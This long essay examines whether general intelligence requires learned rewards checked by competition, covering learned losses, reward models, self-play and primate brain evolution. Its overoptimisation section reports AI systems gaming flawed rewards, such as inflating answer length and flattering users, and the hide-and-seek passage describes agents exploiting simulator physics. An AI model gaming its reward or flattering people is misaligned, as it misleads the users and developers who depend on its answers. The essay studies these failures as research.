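On the view of Singh and colleagues, the addict in George Hotz's post may have the same reward function as everyone else and have learned that a line of white powder predicts reward. Hotz takes the addict's response to the powder as proof that people learn their reward function. If the other description is right, the example shows only that people learn what to expect, so it does not support premise 2. In practice, though, it is hard to tell a reward from a prediction of reward.

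### Learning how to learn

Evolved Policy Gradients, a 2018 OpenAI system, learned a loss in the form of a neural network. In the inner loop, an agent learned a task from scratch, such as moving a gripper to a certain position, by adjusting its behaviour to reduce the network's output. The outer loop measured how much reward the agent earned after this learning, then altered the loss network using evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly different versions and moves towards the ones that do best.

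In one test, the researchers evolved a loss that taught simulated "ants" to walk to targets in the right half of an arena. They then froze the loss and moved the target to the left half, and new ants learned to walk left. Ants trained with a competing method, which had learned an adaptable behaviour instead of a loss, kept walking right. A learned loss can therefore work on a task the outer process never checked, or at least on a very similar one. OpenAI acknowledged that each loss suited only one small family of tasks and would probably be useless for a video game such as Space Invaders, whereas one hand-written loss can teach a huge variety of skills.

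Later systems were more general. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an update rule that was learned entirely in toy environments and also worked to some extent on Atari games. Researchers at Google DeepMind then scaled the idea up in DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). In DiscoRL, a network that begins with random settings defines the loss for a large population of agents, each in its own environment. The outer process estimates how well the agents perform and calculates how to change the network to improve their performance.

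The researchers found that some of the agents' predictions, which had no meaning fixed in advance, came to carry information about upcoming events, such as large rewards. A rule that DiscoRL learned on 57 Atari games also worked in two collections of games it had not encountered. Adding those collections to the training produced a second rule, Disco103. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), Disco103 can match or surpass human-designed methods on Atari and two other benchmarks, including Crafter, which was not part of its training.

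According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project based on the same procedure, reaching the best reported version of the first rule took about 600 million steps of experience for each Atari game, or 34.2 billion in all.

These are the most capable learned losses in this section, but they do little for premise 1. People had already written the scores that the agents were trained to raise, such as points in a game, and the outer process learned an efficient way to raise them. DiscoRL's rule also takes rewards from the environment as an input, so an agent that uses it in a new game still needs a score, and the rule will not supply a complete reward for driving if nobody can write one.

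### Losses learned from people and photographs

Developers of language models do face the problem that premise 1 describes, because no formula measures whether an answer is helpful. They usually ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict the choices. If the model gives answers a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers a is:

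$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, this gives about 0.73. Training adjusts φ, here the reward model's internal numbers, to make people's choices as probable as possible. The language model is then trained to write answers that get high scores.

The outside check on a reward model is human judgement. People compare a language model's answers before it trains against the reward model, and the reward model learns from those comparisons. Poison, by contrast, acted on what the sweet-eating creature did after it had learned. Unless the developers collect new judgements, nobody checks how the language model behaves once it has trained against the reward model.

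A *generative adversarial network* learns a loss from photographs in a similar way, so nobody has to define what makes an image look realistic. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. A second, the discriminator, receives a mixture of generated images and real photographs and estimates the probability that each is real. A common loss for the generator is −ln D, where D is the discriminator's estimate for a generated image. The loss is 2.3 when D is 0.1 and falls to 0.11 when D is 0.9.

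The training program checks the discriminator against the collection of photographs, since it has a record of which images came from there. Only these photographs connect the contest between the two networks to real faces. Both networks usually keep learning. If the discriminator stopped, the generator could keep changing its images to exploit the discriminator's mistakes, whether or not the images looked like faces.

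### Optimising a learned reward too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a learner optimizes against a fixed reward model. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels.

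They then optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by a simpler method called *best-of-n*, which generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curve, they measured how far the optimised model's answers had moved from those of the original model. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward was close to:

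$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constant α measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly its benefits wear off. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, beyond which the answers are worse than with no optimisation. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of about 150 answers makes d equal to 2 and gives a gain of 1. Choosing the best of about 22,000 makes d equal to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75.

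Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. This is a better test than fitting a curve to known results. For reinforcement learning, the best formula was d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

Part of the explanation is luck. Suppose a proxy score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and that both are normally distributed with equal variance. The answer with the highest score has probably benefited from a favourable error, and on average only half of its apparent advantage is real. Optimisation is therefore less effective than it looks, but this effect alone wouldn't make true quality fall.

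Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall on answers unlike those in the original comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in those comparisons, a reward model may learn to favour length. The language model then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps, as Gao and colleagues had seen in other experiments. Sweetness, a good sign of nourishment in one world, became a bad sign when the world was different. A language model's reward can fail without a change of world, because the model's own learning leads it to produce answers unlike those in the comparisons.

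*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a reward model's average accuracy offers little protection. The model can be right about most of the answers that people compared, but optimisation concentrates on answers that it scores too highly.

### What later work adds

The models in the 2022 study were small by current standards, so later evidence matters. One possible remedy was to remove the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality, as judged by GPT-4, still rose and then fell, and that the formula for reinforcement learning still fitted. The problem is therefore not specific to methods that use a separate reward model.

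Another remedy is to keep asking people. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model with fresh labels. If the learner covers the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, the gold reward increases by:

$$\beta d \ln k$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds, from one to two, two to four, or four to eight, adds about 0.69βd. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, but later research also found diminishing gains. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation but helped less each time.

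Developers can also collect more comparisons before they start. In the 2022 study, a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and more data helped after that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much it helps. If M is the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

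$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$$

More optimisation helps only until K reaches about ln M, after which the comparisons contain too little information to guide it. In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. The formula fitted very well in tests without labelling errors, but ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, so slow growth is better supported than the exact curve.

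Gao and colleagues had a large model supply the "true" preferences instead of human judges, and so did Aouad and colleagues. This leaves out people's mistakes, such as preferring an answer that only appears correct. Aouad and colleagues also selected among answers from a fixed language model instead of training it. Real systems may therefore have problems that these curves do not show.

The basic problem has also appeared outside preference studies. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple grid worlds for language-model agents. It concludes that exploiting a flawed reward is a structural result of using capable models to optimise stand-ins for the real goal. It cites flattery by OpenAI's chat models in 2025 as evidence that existing remedies had not solved the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that developers test the final system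 with human judgements not used in its training, whatever its reward model's score.

This evidence supports a stronger version of premise 3. A check while the reward is being learned may be enough for modest optimisation, or for a task like sending ants to the other side of an arena. A learner that optimises much harder also needs outside checks on its resulting behaviour, repeated as that behaviour changes.

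### Slow, true losses and fast, fallible ones

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that a system should have a learned reward even if an outside check is more trustworthy, because the most trustworthy checks are usually too slow to learn from. Its example is a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owners make millions of decisions over many years and receive one bit of information at the end. If the business fails, the owners can't tell from the bankruptcy alone whether the cause was a bad accountant, too little research or a new law.

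Companies therefore use faster measures, which they can check every day but which may be wrong. Gwern finds the same arrangement in several places:

| System | Slow outer loss | Fast inner loss |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Bankruptcy | Internal measures, such as the number of daily users |
| Animal | Failure to survive and reproduce | Rewards and predictions in the brain |
| Game-playing agents | Losing the match | Learned values for events during the match |

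The last row refers to a 2018 DeepMind system that played capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. Each of its 30 agents used reinforcement learning to earn internal rewards for events such as taking a flag. An agent could earn many of these rewards while neglecting its team and losing. After each set of matches, an outer process therefore replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of more successful ones. The copying and altering included the internal rewards, so winning determined which of them were kept.

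An outer loss must be able to overrule the inner one, and the learner must not be able to turn it off. Gwern illustrates this with the physician Paul Brand's attempt to make artificial pain for people who had lost the ability to feel pain because of leprosy or diabetes. Gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and gave a warning, but patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the designers added electric shocks, some patients disabled the system, did the dangerous thing and switched it back on.

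Gwern concludes that pain has to hurt and be hard to dismiss because we don't plan well enough to be trusted with a mild warning. Pain is an outer loss that checks our plans, but it is also an inner loss produced by evolution, and it can be wrong, as in chronic pain. A system can have more than two levels, and a check at one level can itself need checking.

Gwern calls the outer loss ground truth and, in one passage, "uncheatable". That word seems too strong for bankruptcy, since he says himself that successful large companies can coast on monopoly power and that one like Sears may take decades to fail. Bankruptcy also tests only whether a company can pay its debts, so a profitable cigarette company passes. Similarly, a machine whose reward was checked only by survival might become very good at surviving without being useful to the people who built it.

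A check also doesn't produce improvement by itself. Companies differ, and bankruptcy eliminates some of them, but a successful company cannot copy itself the way a bacterium can. Gwern thinks this is why companies do not steadily evolve into better ones. In the two-level form, F only supplies a score. The outer process also has to keep the values of φ that did well and try small changes to them. Otherwise the creature in the poisonous world dies, and no creature with a better sense of taste replaces it.

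### A reward that adapts to its user

Silver and Sutton propose a learned reward, with people providing the outside check. A neural network would take in an agent's interactions with its user and surroundings and output the reward as a single number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asked to get fitter, or on exam results if the user wanted to learn Spanish.

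The agent would spend most of its time trying to increase these measurements. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would change how the network selected and combined the measurements. In the two-level form, φ determines how much each measurement counts and F is the user's satisfaction. If the agent raised someone's step count by having them walk on an injured knee, their complaint could lead the network to give steps less weight.

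Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of learning in this way. The overoptimisation results give some reason to doubt this. In 2022, reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons before they became useful, which would take a user making one comparison a day more than five years. A network that had first learned from many other users would need far fewer, but it might start with other people's priorities.

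User satisfaction can also be a poor check, since an agent could please its user by finding an easier Spanish exam. This is less likely if the user later travels to Madrid and reports how well they managed there. Silver and Sutton describe the proposal as a sketch, so there are no results yet. But unlike ordinary reward models, it would rely on users' judgments of what happened after the agent acted.

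### Whether general ability needs a complete reward

Language models are a serious challenge to Premise 1, the starting point for this argument. The loss for next-word prediction can be written in one line of code and has no φ to learn. Yet training on it produced DeepSeek-V4-Pro's exam results in law, medicine and mathematics before any reward training. Silver and Sutton, who want to move beyond human data, grant that language models have achieved "a sweeping level of generality".

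This loss is far from complete, as a defender of premise 1 could point out. It treats falsehoods in the training text the same as truths, and it doesn't specify whether the model should lie, flatter or help someone build a weapon, which is why developers went on to use reward models. But the model trained on this incomplete loss still gained broad ability. People's preferences did enter the training through the text they wrote, without an outer process first having to learn a loss.

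A similar argument applies to rewards. Silver and Sutton cite the unproven hypothesis that one simple reward, pursued very effectively in a complex environment, might be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence, because reaching even a simple goal there can require many skills. They also point out that a single fixed reward would not seem to produce an AI that users could steer towards whatever they want. An incomplete reward could therefore make a machine capable without making it do what people ask.

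Hotz's own list of possible inherited drives weakens his case somewhat, because it includes prediction and curiosity. Programmers can write a loss for prediction and can at least attempt one for curiosity. Writing as geohot, he suggests that the two might combine into a drive to "maximize the derivative of compression", which roughly means seeking experiences that improve one's predictions fastest. He even says that adding curiosity and self-preservation to simple rewards "might not end up being too hard".

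Premise 1 is therefore probably true if it is about conduct, since nobody knows how to write down everything we want from a driver, let alone from a general-purpose machine. That is a good reason to learn rewards from people and to keep checking the learned rewards. But general intelligence is an ability, and a machine could have it without anyone having fully specified how the machine should use it.

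## Whether the outside check must be competition with other agents

Poison was an outside check on the creature with a taste for sweet things, and it involved no rival. But premise 4 of the competition argument is that only competition with other agents supplies a check that is broad enough for general intelligence and keeps getting harder. Poison fails that standard because a creature that has learned to avoid it faces no further test.

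### What rivals add

A learner's score on a fixed set of driving tests, F(θ), depends only on its own behaviour, θ. Its score in a match, F(θ, θ′), also depends on the opponent's behaviour, θ′. A chess player who won 90% of her games against an opponent last year may win only half this year without playing any worse, because the opponent has improved. She has to improve too to get her old score back.

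Chess is a direct contest, in which one side can win only if the other loses. Competition for scarce resources is less direct. Two birds that never meet still compete if they eat berries from the same bushes, because when one gets better at finding berries, it leaves fewer for the other.

In self-play, a learner trains with copies or earlier versions of itself, so the other players are always about as good as it is but may share its blind spots. The copies don't have to compete. In the driving simulator GIGAFLOW, for example, they mostly had to avoid hitting each other.

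Cooperation can also make a task harder, since a footballer whose team-mates start to play faster has to keep up. If partners or problems that change work as well as rivals, experiments with many agents do not support premise 4, even when some of the agents are competing.

### Programs that evolved against rivals

In 1990 the computer scientist Danny Hillis reported an early case in which competition improved results. He was evolving sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that put numbers in order. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two positions if they are out of order, and a shorter list is better. The best network known for 16 numbers used 60 comparisons. Ordinary evolution got Hillis down to 65. He then let the test cases evolve too, favouring those that exposed mistakes in the networks, and got down to 61.

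The rivals in this experiment were lists of numbers, which few people would call agents. They helped because they evolved towards inputs that the current networks sorted incorrectly. In principle, a fixed test could also have checked the networks completely, because a network that correctly sorts all 65,536 (2¹⁶) sequences of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 numbers. The evolving tests took far less computing than running every sequence on every candidate, but they were not the only possible check.

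*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) studied more lifelike rivals. It used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A "host" program obtains resources by performing at least one of nine logic functions. The simplest needs one basic operation, while the hardest, which tests whether two inputs are equal, needs five. The shortest program for the hardest function has nearly 20 instructions that must work together. A host got no more resources for performing this function than for performing the simplest.

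Parasite programs put indirect pressure on the hosts to change. A parasite could infect a host that performed the same function, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. A host could escape by switching to a function that the parasites didn't perform. The hardest function evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

Further runs showed which features of the parasites mattered. When the researchers froze the mix of parasites at the halfway point, hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than with parasites that kept evolving. The same happened when the researchers replayed the parasites' changes from an earlier run, so that the parasites changed over time but didn't respond to the current hosts. When each side had only one individual at a time, hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.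 The full effect therefore needed a varied population of rivals that responded to what the hosts did.

But in an earlier Avida study, 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest function without parasites, so parasites were unnecessary. The researchers had rewarded the eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for harder ones, so that useful pieces of program could accumulate. The two studies differed in other ways, so 23 against 17 does not prove that rewards work better. The advantage of parasites was that nobody had to work out the intermediate steps. Working them out is easy for nine logic functions but may be impossible for general intelligence.

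### Contests in games

AlphaZero, which learned without human games, is the best-known success of self-play. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In training, it played against a copy of itself, which supplied positions of suitable difficulty, but the rules of chess determined who had won. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

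Contests can also produce skills that are not directly rewarded. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of one to three simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare. The only other scoring rule was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents earned nothing for touching the objects.

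The hiders first learned to run away. After about 25 million games they were building shelters out of boxes, and after another 75 million the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb in. About 10 million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

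Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem, as premise 4 predicts. For comparison, the researchers trained agents that earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes a good deal when novelty was measured only by the boxes' locations, but much less when it was measured by everything the agents could observe. Someone therefore had to choose what was worth exploring, whereas the hiders and seekers came to use boxes and ramps through competition, without such help.

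However, Baker and colleagues thought the game would probably not produce further strategies unless the environment changed. Riding on boxes also depended on the program letting agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. An opponent gives a player no reason to avoid such tricks, and may have to learn them too.

The skills did not transfer well either. The researchers gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same kind of arena. On three, including locking boxes in the right order, the trained agents did slightly better than agents without this training. Another task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The trained agents learned it slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though they had already played hundreds of millions of games that rewarded building shelters.

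DeepMind's XLand project (2021) produced broader skill by varying the game as well as the opponents. A program generated three-dimensional worlds and goals, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow cube, from about 10¹⁸ possible games. Other agents were sometimes opponents and sometimes partners. Before training an agent on a task, the program ran ten attempts by the agent and ten by a policy that moved randomly or did nothing. It used the results to select tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for that agent. Periodically, it replaced weaker agents with copies of agents that did better across many tasks.

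The agents could then play games they had never trained on, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture-the-flag. That is much better evidence of general ability than winning one game, though the new games were still limited to the kinds of goal the program could generate. But it is not clear how much of this ability came from competition, because the changing tasks came largely from the generator, and people had designed the measure of competence used to choose which agents to copy.

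### Language models that train themselves

Self-play has also improved language models at subjects very different from the games they played. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. The only reward came at the end of each game, when the winner received 1 and the loser −1. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, went from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and academic reasoning.

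When the researchers instead trained the same model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its progress on the academic tests levelled off. It had apparently learned to exploit that opponent's habits. In self-play, its win rate against a slightly earlier version stayed at 51–52% throughout, because the opponent was improving nearly as fast.

Some of the gain came from the games and not from the competition. A copy of Qwen3-4B-Base that imitated 25,000 games by a stronger model reached 39.7%, more than half of the improvement. Self-play also raised the score of a model already trained to reason by only 1.4 points, from 60.4% to 61.8%. This suggests that the games helped the base model partly by bringing out abilities it had acquired from text. Training by competition alone was also unstable. Liu and colleagues had to judge each result against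 the average for the player's role, since the first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage. Without this correction, the model eventually stopped writing out its reasoning.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the opponent with a problem-setter. A single language model both invents programming puzzles and solves them. To solve a puzzle, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The computer runs the code to check that each puzzle works and to mark the answer.

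The solver's basic reward is a checkable one, like DeepSeek-R1's. The setter's depends on the solver's average success, $\bar{r}$, over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{setter}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The setter earns 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, 0.25 if it succeeds in six, and nothing if it succeeds in all or none. So the setter does best with puzzles that are hard but possible, and has to find harder ones as the solver improves. This is partly a contest, since the setter gains when the solver struggles, but in a pure contest the setter would also gain from impossible puzzles.

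Training raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined measure of programming and mathematics. Among comparable models trained on problems that people collected, the best scored 48.6, although some were still better at mathematics alone. Larger models gained more, with the increase rising from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The training used no outside problems, but the starting models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

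In this system, the test kept getting harder while the outside check, running the code, stayed the same. This is a counterexample to premise 4 within programming. It is unclear whether either method would add much to a leading model of 2026, because all the models in these two studies were small and the gains from *SPIRAL* shrank when the model could already reason.

### Evolution without goals or rewards

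*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, removed the score altogether. It simulated worlds with up to about 60,000 agents, each controlled by a small neural network without memory. An agent needed water, energy and biomass, the material bodies are made of. Once it had collected enough, it could produce a copy of itself with small random changes. The agents did not learn during their lives, so behaviour could change only through these mutations.

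In one set of worlds, water lay beside a beach. Agents that wandered inland often failed to find their way back and died there, so biomass built up on land and became scarce in the water. Some populations evolved the ability to walk inland, eat and return. The researchers ran each combination of world size and senses four times, with and without an internal compass:

| Width of world, in squares | Compass: trips evolved | Compass: died out | No compass: trips evolved | No compass: died out |
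|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 |

The outcome depended on having the right sense and enough space. In a larger set of runs, populations died out about 25 times as often in worlds 128 squares wide as in worlds 512 squares wide. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, explained in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out by an early accident, so useful behaviour has time to become established.

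Vision helped in separate runs in which agents could also kill each other. In the largest of these worlds, agents that could see the squares around them attacked about a quarter as often as blind ones, but killed about 0.73 agents per attack, compared with 0.24 for blind agents. Their populations were nearly three times as large because they found food more efficiently.

These results support the idea that survival can replace a written goal, at least for simple behaviour. They are weaker evidence that agents need rivals. The researchers had switched off attacks in the beach worlds, so the agents there competed only for food and space, and the problem they had to solve was finding the way back to water. The researchers did not compare them with agents that had as much food as they needed, so the study cannot isolate the effect of competition. Walsman also does not present the work as a way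 to engineer AI in the near term.

### Going round in circles

A rival that keeps changing does not necessarily become harder to beat. Suppose a learner always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. A version trained to beat it will always play paper, the next will always play scissors, and the fourth will always play rock again. The fourth is no harder to beat than the first, even though each version always beats the one before it.

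A better measure of progress is how much a perfectly prepared opponent could win. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the opponent's best reply earns on average:

$$\max(r - s,\; p - r,\; s - p)$$

The three terms are the results of replying with paper, scissors and rock. A player who always chooses rock has r = 1, so the opponent can win 1 point per game. The maximum falls to zero only when r, p and s are all one third. None of the versions in the circle brings the maximum closer to zero, because each prepares only for its predecessor.

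Bigger games can contain similar circles. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies, one army may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) therefore trained in a league. Its main agents played against each other and against saved copies of earlier agents, and they played more often against opponents that were hard for them to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses, some only in the current main agents and others in the whole league. They did not have to be good all-round players.

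In AlphaStar's training, a main agent lost matches if it forgot how to beat an old strategy. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, though it started by imitating recordings of human games. Its designers had to decide how to match agents against each other, which suggests that rivals are most useful when someone or something organises the matches.

The Avida parasites evolved something similar to the league. Individual parasites often evolved to perform four or five functions, including some that hosts had abandoned, which Zaman and colleagues describe as a memory of earlier hosts. Hosts therefore could not escape by returning to an old function, and the remaining functions were usually harder. Without this memory, hosts and parasites could have alternated between two functions forever, since no function was better than the others in itself.

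Even when agents don't beat one another in a circle, a win rate means little unless we know who the opponent was. In *SPIRAL*, a model trained only on negotiation and one trained only on poker each won about 99% of their games of Pig, a dice game, against Gemini 2.0 Flash. But when models trained on different games played Pig against each other, the poker model won 92% of its games and the negotiation model won 1%.

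### Competition within niches

Evolution is the main inspiration for premise 4, but most living things do not compete with most others. Mani Hamidi of the University of Tübingen made this point in a 2026 talk, which Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* summarises. He quoted the observation that grass does not preclude grasshoppers, "nor do bacteria compete directly with bears". Competition mostly takes place within a *niche*, a particular way of living, and an organism that finds an empty niche may avoid competition for a while.

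On this account, competition improves organisms within a niche, but much of life's variety comes from organisms that moved into new ones. This weakens the argument that competition produces general intelligence. Competition among grasshoppers selects for better grasshoppers, which need not have more general abilities. LeCun and his co-authors similarly argued that evolution had made humans specialists. Competition could favour general ability if rivals kept changing the problem in many different ways, but then the variety of problems would matter at least as much as the competition.

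Hamidi also discussed two ways to get variety without ranking competitors. One is POET, an algorithm in which the learner's surroundings evolve along with it and become harder as it masters the easier ones. The surroundings don't gain anything when the learner fails, so they are not rivals in the usual sense.

The other way is a *minimal criterion*, a fixed threshold for survival. Anything that meets the threshold can reproduce, and exceeding it brings no advantage. This preserves many different solutions that a contest might eliminate. But the threshold does not rise, so something else, such as changing surroundings, would have to keep producing new challenges.

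### How the alternatives compare

Premise 4 requires an outside check to be broad and to keep getting harder. A check also has to resist gaming, or a learner will satisfy it without acquiring the ability it is supposed to measure.

| Check | Breadth | Resistance to gaming | Does it keep getting harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition with other agents | As broad as the game or world they share | Rivals punish each other's weaknesses, but both sides can exploit faults in the simulator | Yes, while rivals improve, the world leaves room for new strategies and play does not go in circles |
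| Proof checker or running code | Narrow: mathematics and programs | Very high for proofs; lower for code, because tests can miss faults | Only if someone or something sets harder problems |
| Physical experiments | Any question with a measurable result | High, if the measurement captures what matters | Only if someone or something chooses harder questions |
| Human judgement | Very broad, including conversation and care | Low: people can prefer answers that only appear correct | Up to the limit of what people can judge |
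| Fixed survival threshold | As broad as the environment | Moderate: a learner cannot argue with death, but may find an easy way to stay alive | No, unless the environment changes |

No check in the table is best on all three counts. Human judgement covers the most subjects but is the easiest to game. A proof checker is hard to game but covers few subjects. Competition does best on the third count, which makes it attractive, but it covers only what the contest tests.

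Premise 4 also conflates two jobs, setting the problem and judging the result. A chess opponent sets the problem, but the rules decide who has won. When the jobs are separate, a fixed judge is not a disadvantage, because something else can set harder problems. In *Absolute Zero* the model itself does this, and in XLand a program that generates games did much of it. An examiner who wants students to improve can also set harder problems without competing with them.

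Premise 4, that competition is necessary, is false for logic functions and programming, where learners have acquired difficult skills without rivals. Nobody has shown that any single check, including competition, is broad enough for general intelligence. But a machine could combine several, such as a proof checker for mathematics, experiments for chemistry and human judgement for conversation, with harder problems in each as it improves. Nobody has shown that such a combination would produce general intelligence, but premise 4 implies that it could not, and neither George Hotz's post nor these experiments give a reason to think so.

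Premise 4 is much more plausible if it claims only that competition has practical advantages. Rivals are an efficient source of new problems when matches are quick, the winner is obvious and designers don't know which skill a learner needs next. Hide-and-seek met all three conditions. Driving on public roads meets none of them, since most drivers aren't competing and want everyone to arrive safely.

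## Whether human drives can be reproduced without repeating evolution

A machine that can learn without rivals still needs a goal. George Hotz, writing as geohot, wants to capture the inherited basis of human reward, but he doubts it can be learned except through ages of survival competition. His doubt supports the competition claim only if engineers cannot copy the basis that evolution produced, and if a machine needs that basis to become generally intelligent.

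Penicillin is an example of something that can be made in a different way from how it originated. Moulds evolved it, probably as a weapon against bacteria, but chemists can make it from simpler chemicals without repeating that evolution. Doctors can often do without it, because chemists have invented antibacterial drugs that no organism makes.

### Why human brains grew

Research on how human intelligence evolved has mostly been about brain size. According to the *social brain hypothesis*, primates evolved large brains to cope with life in complicated groups. The *Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis* emphasises competition within those groups, such as deceiving others, seeing through deception and forming alliances against rivals. This is close to Hotz's view because it involves an arms race. If some monkeys get better at hiding food, others benefit from getting better at finding it, which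 makes hiding it harder.

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported in 1992 that primates living in larger groups tended to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, and that the share of fruit in their diet made no difference. DeCasien, Williams and Higham came to the opposite conclusion in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), using a much larger sample of species and allowing for body size and for how closely the species were related. They found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but that measures of social life did not predict brain size.

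DeCasien explains in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a protective skin, so finding and eating it may take more intelligence than eating leaves. Fruit also provides more energy, which could help fuel a larger brain. Diet might then explain how primates could support large brains, but not what they used them for. DeCasien also says, in the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017), that foraging, social structure and cognitive ability probably evolved together.

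Other research has not settled the matter. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* judged the evidence for ecological causes in humans relatively weak. Street, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Correction for Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history*, withdrew a reported link between brain size and group size after finding an error in their data. But *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) suggests the answer depends on the part of the brain. Daily travel distance, a sign of how hard it is to find food, helped predict the size of the whole brain and of both regions studied. Population density, a sign of how demanding social life is, mattered about as much as distance for one region but much less for the whole brain.

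These studies also have a common weakness, since large brains might allow animals to live in large groups instead of evolving because of them.

### A model of human brain growth

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) presents a mathematical model of how females divide their energy between brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. A larger brain uses more energy but supports more skill, which a female uses to obtain food. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mix of challenges the females faced and looked for the mix that best reproduced the brain and body size of adult humans.

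| Challenge | Share in the best match | Effect on brain size of replacing ecological challenges with this one |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological: one individual against nature | 60% | Not applicable |
| Cooperative: two partners against nature | 30% | Smaller, because each can rely on the other's skill |
| Competition between individuals | About 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how quickly extra skill stops paying off |
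| Competition between groups: two partners against two others | 10% | Usually smaller |

The percentages are shares of the challenges that individuals face and don't measure how much each type of challenge contributed to brain growth. Cooperative challenges make up 30% of the best match, even though increasing their share shrinks the brain. The best match for Neanderthals had 80% ecological challenges, 20% cooperative challenges and no competition.

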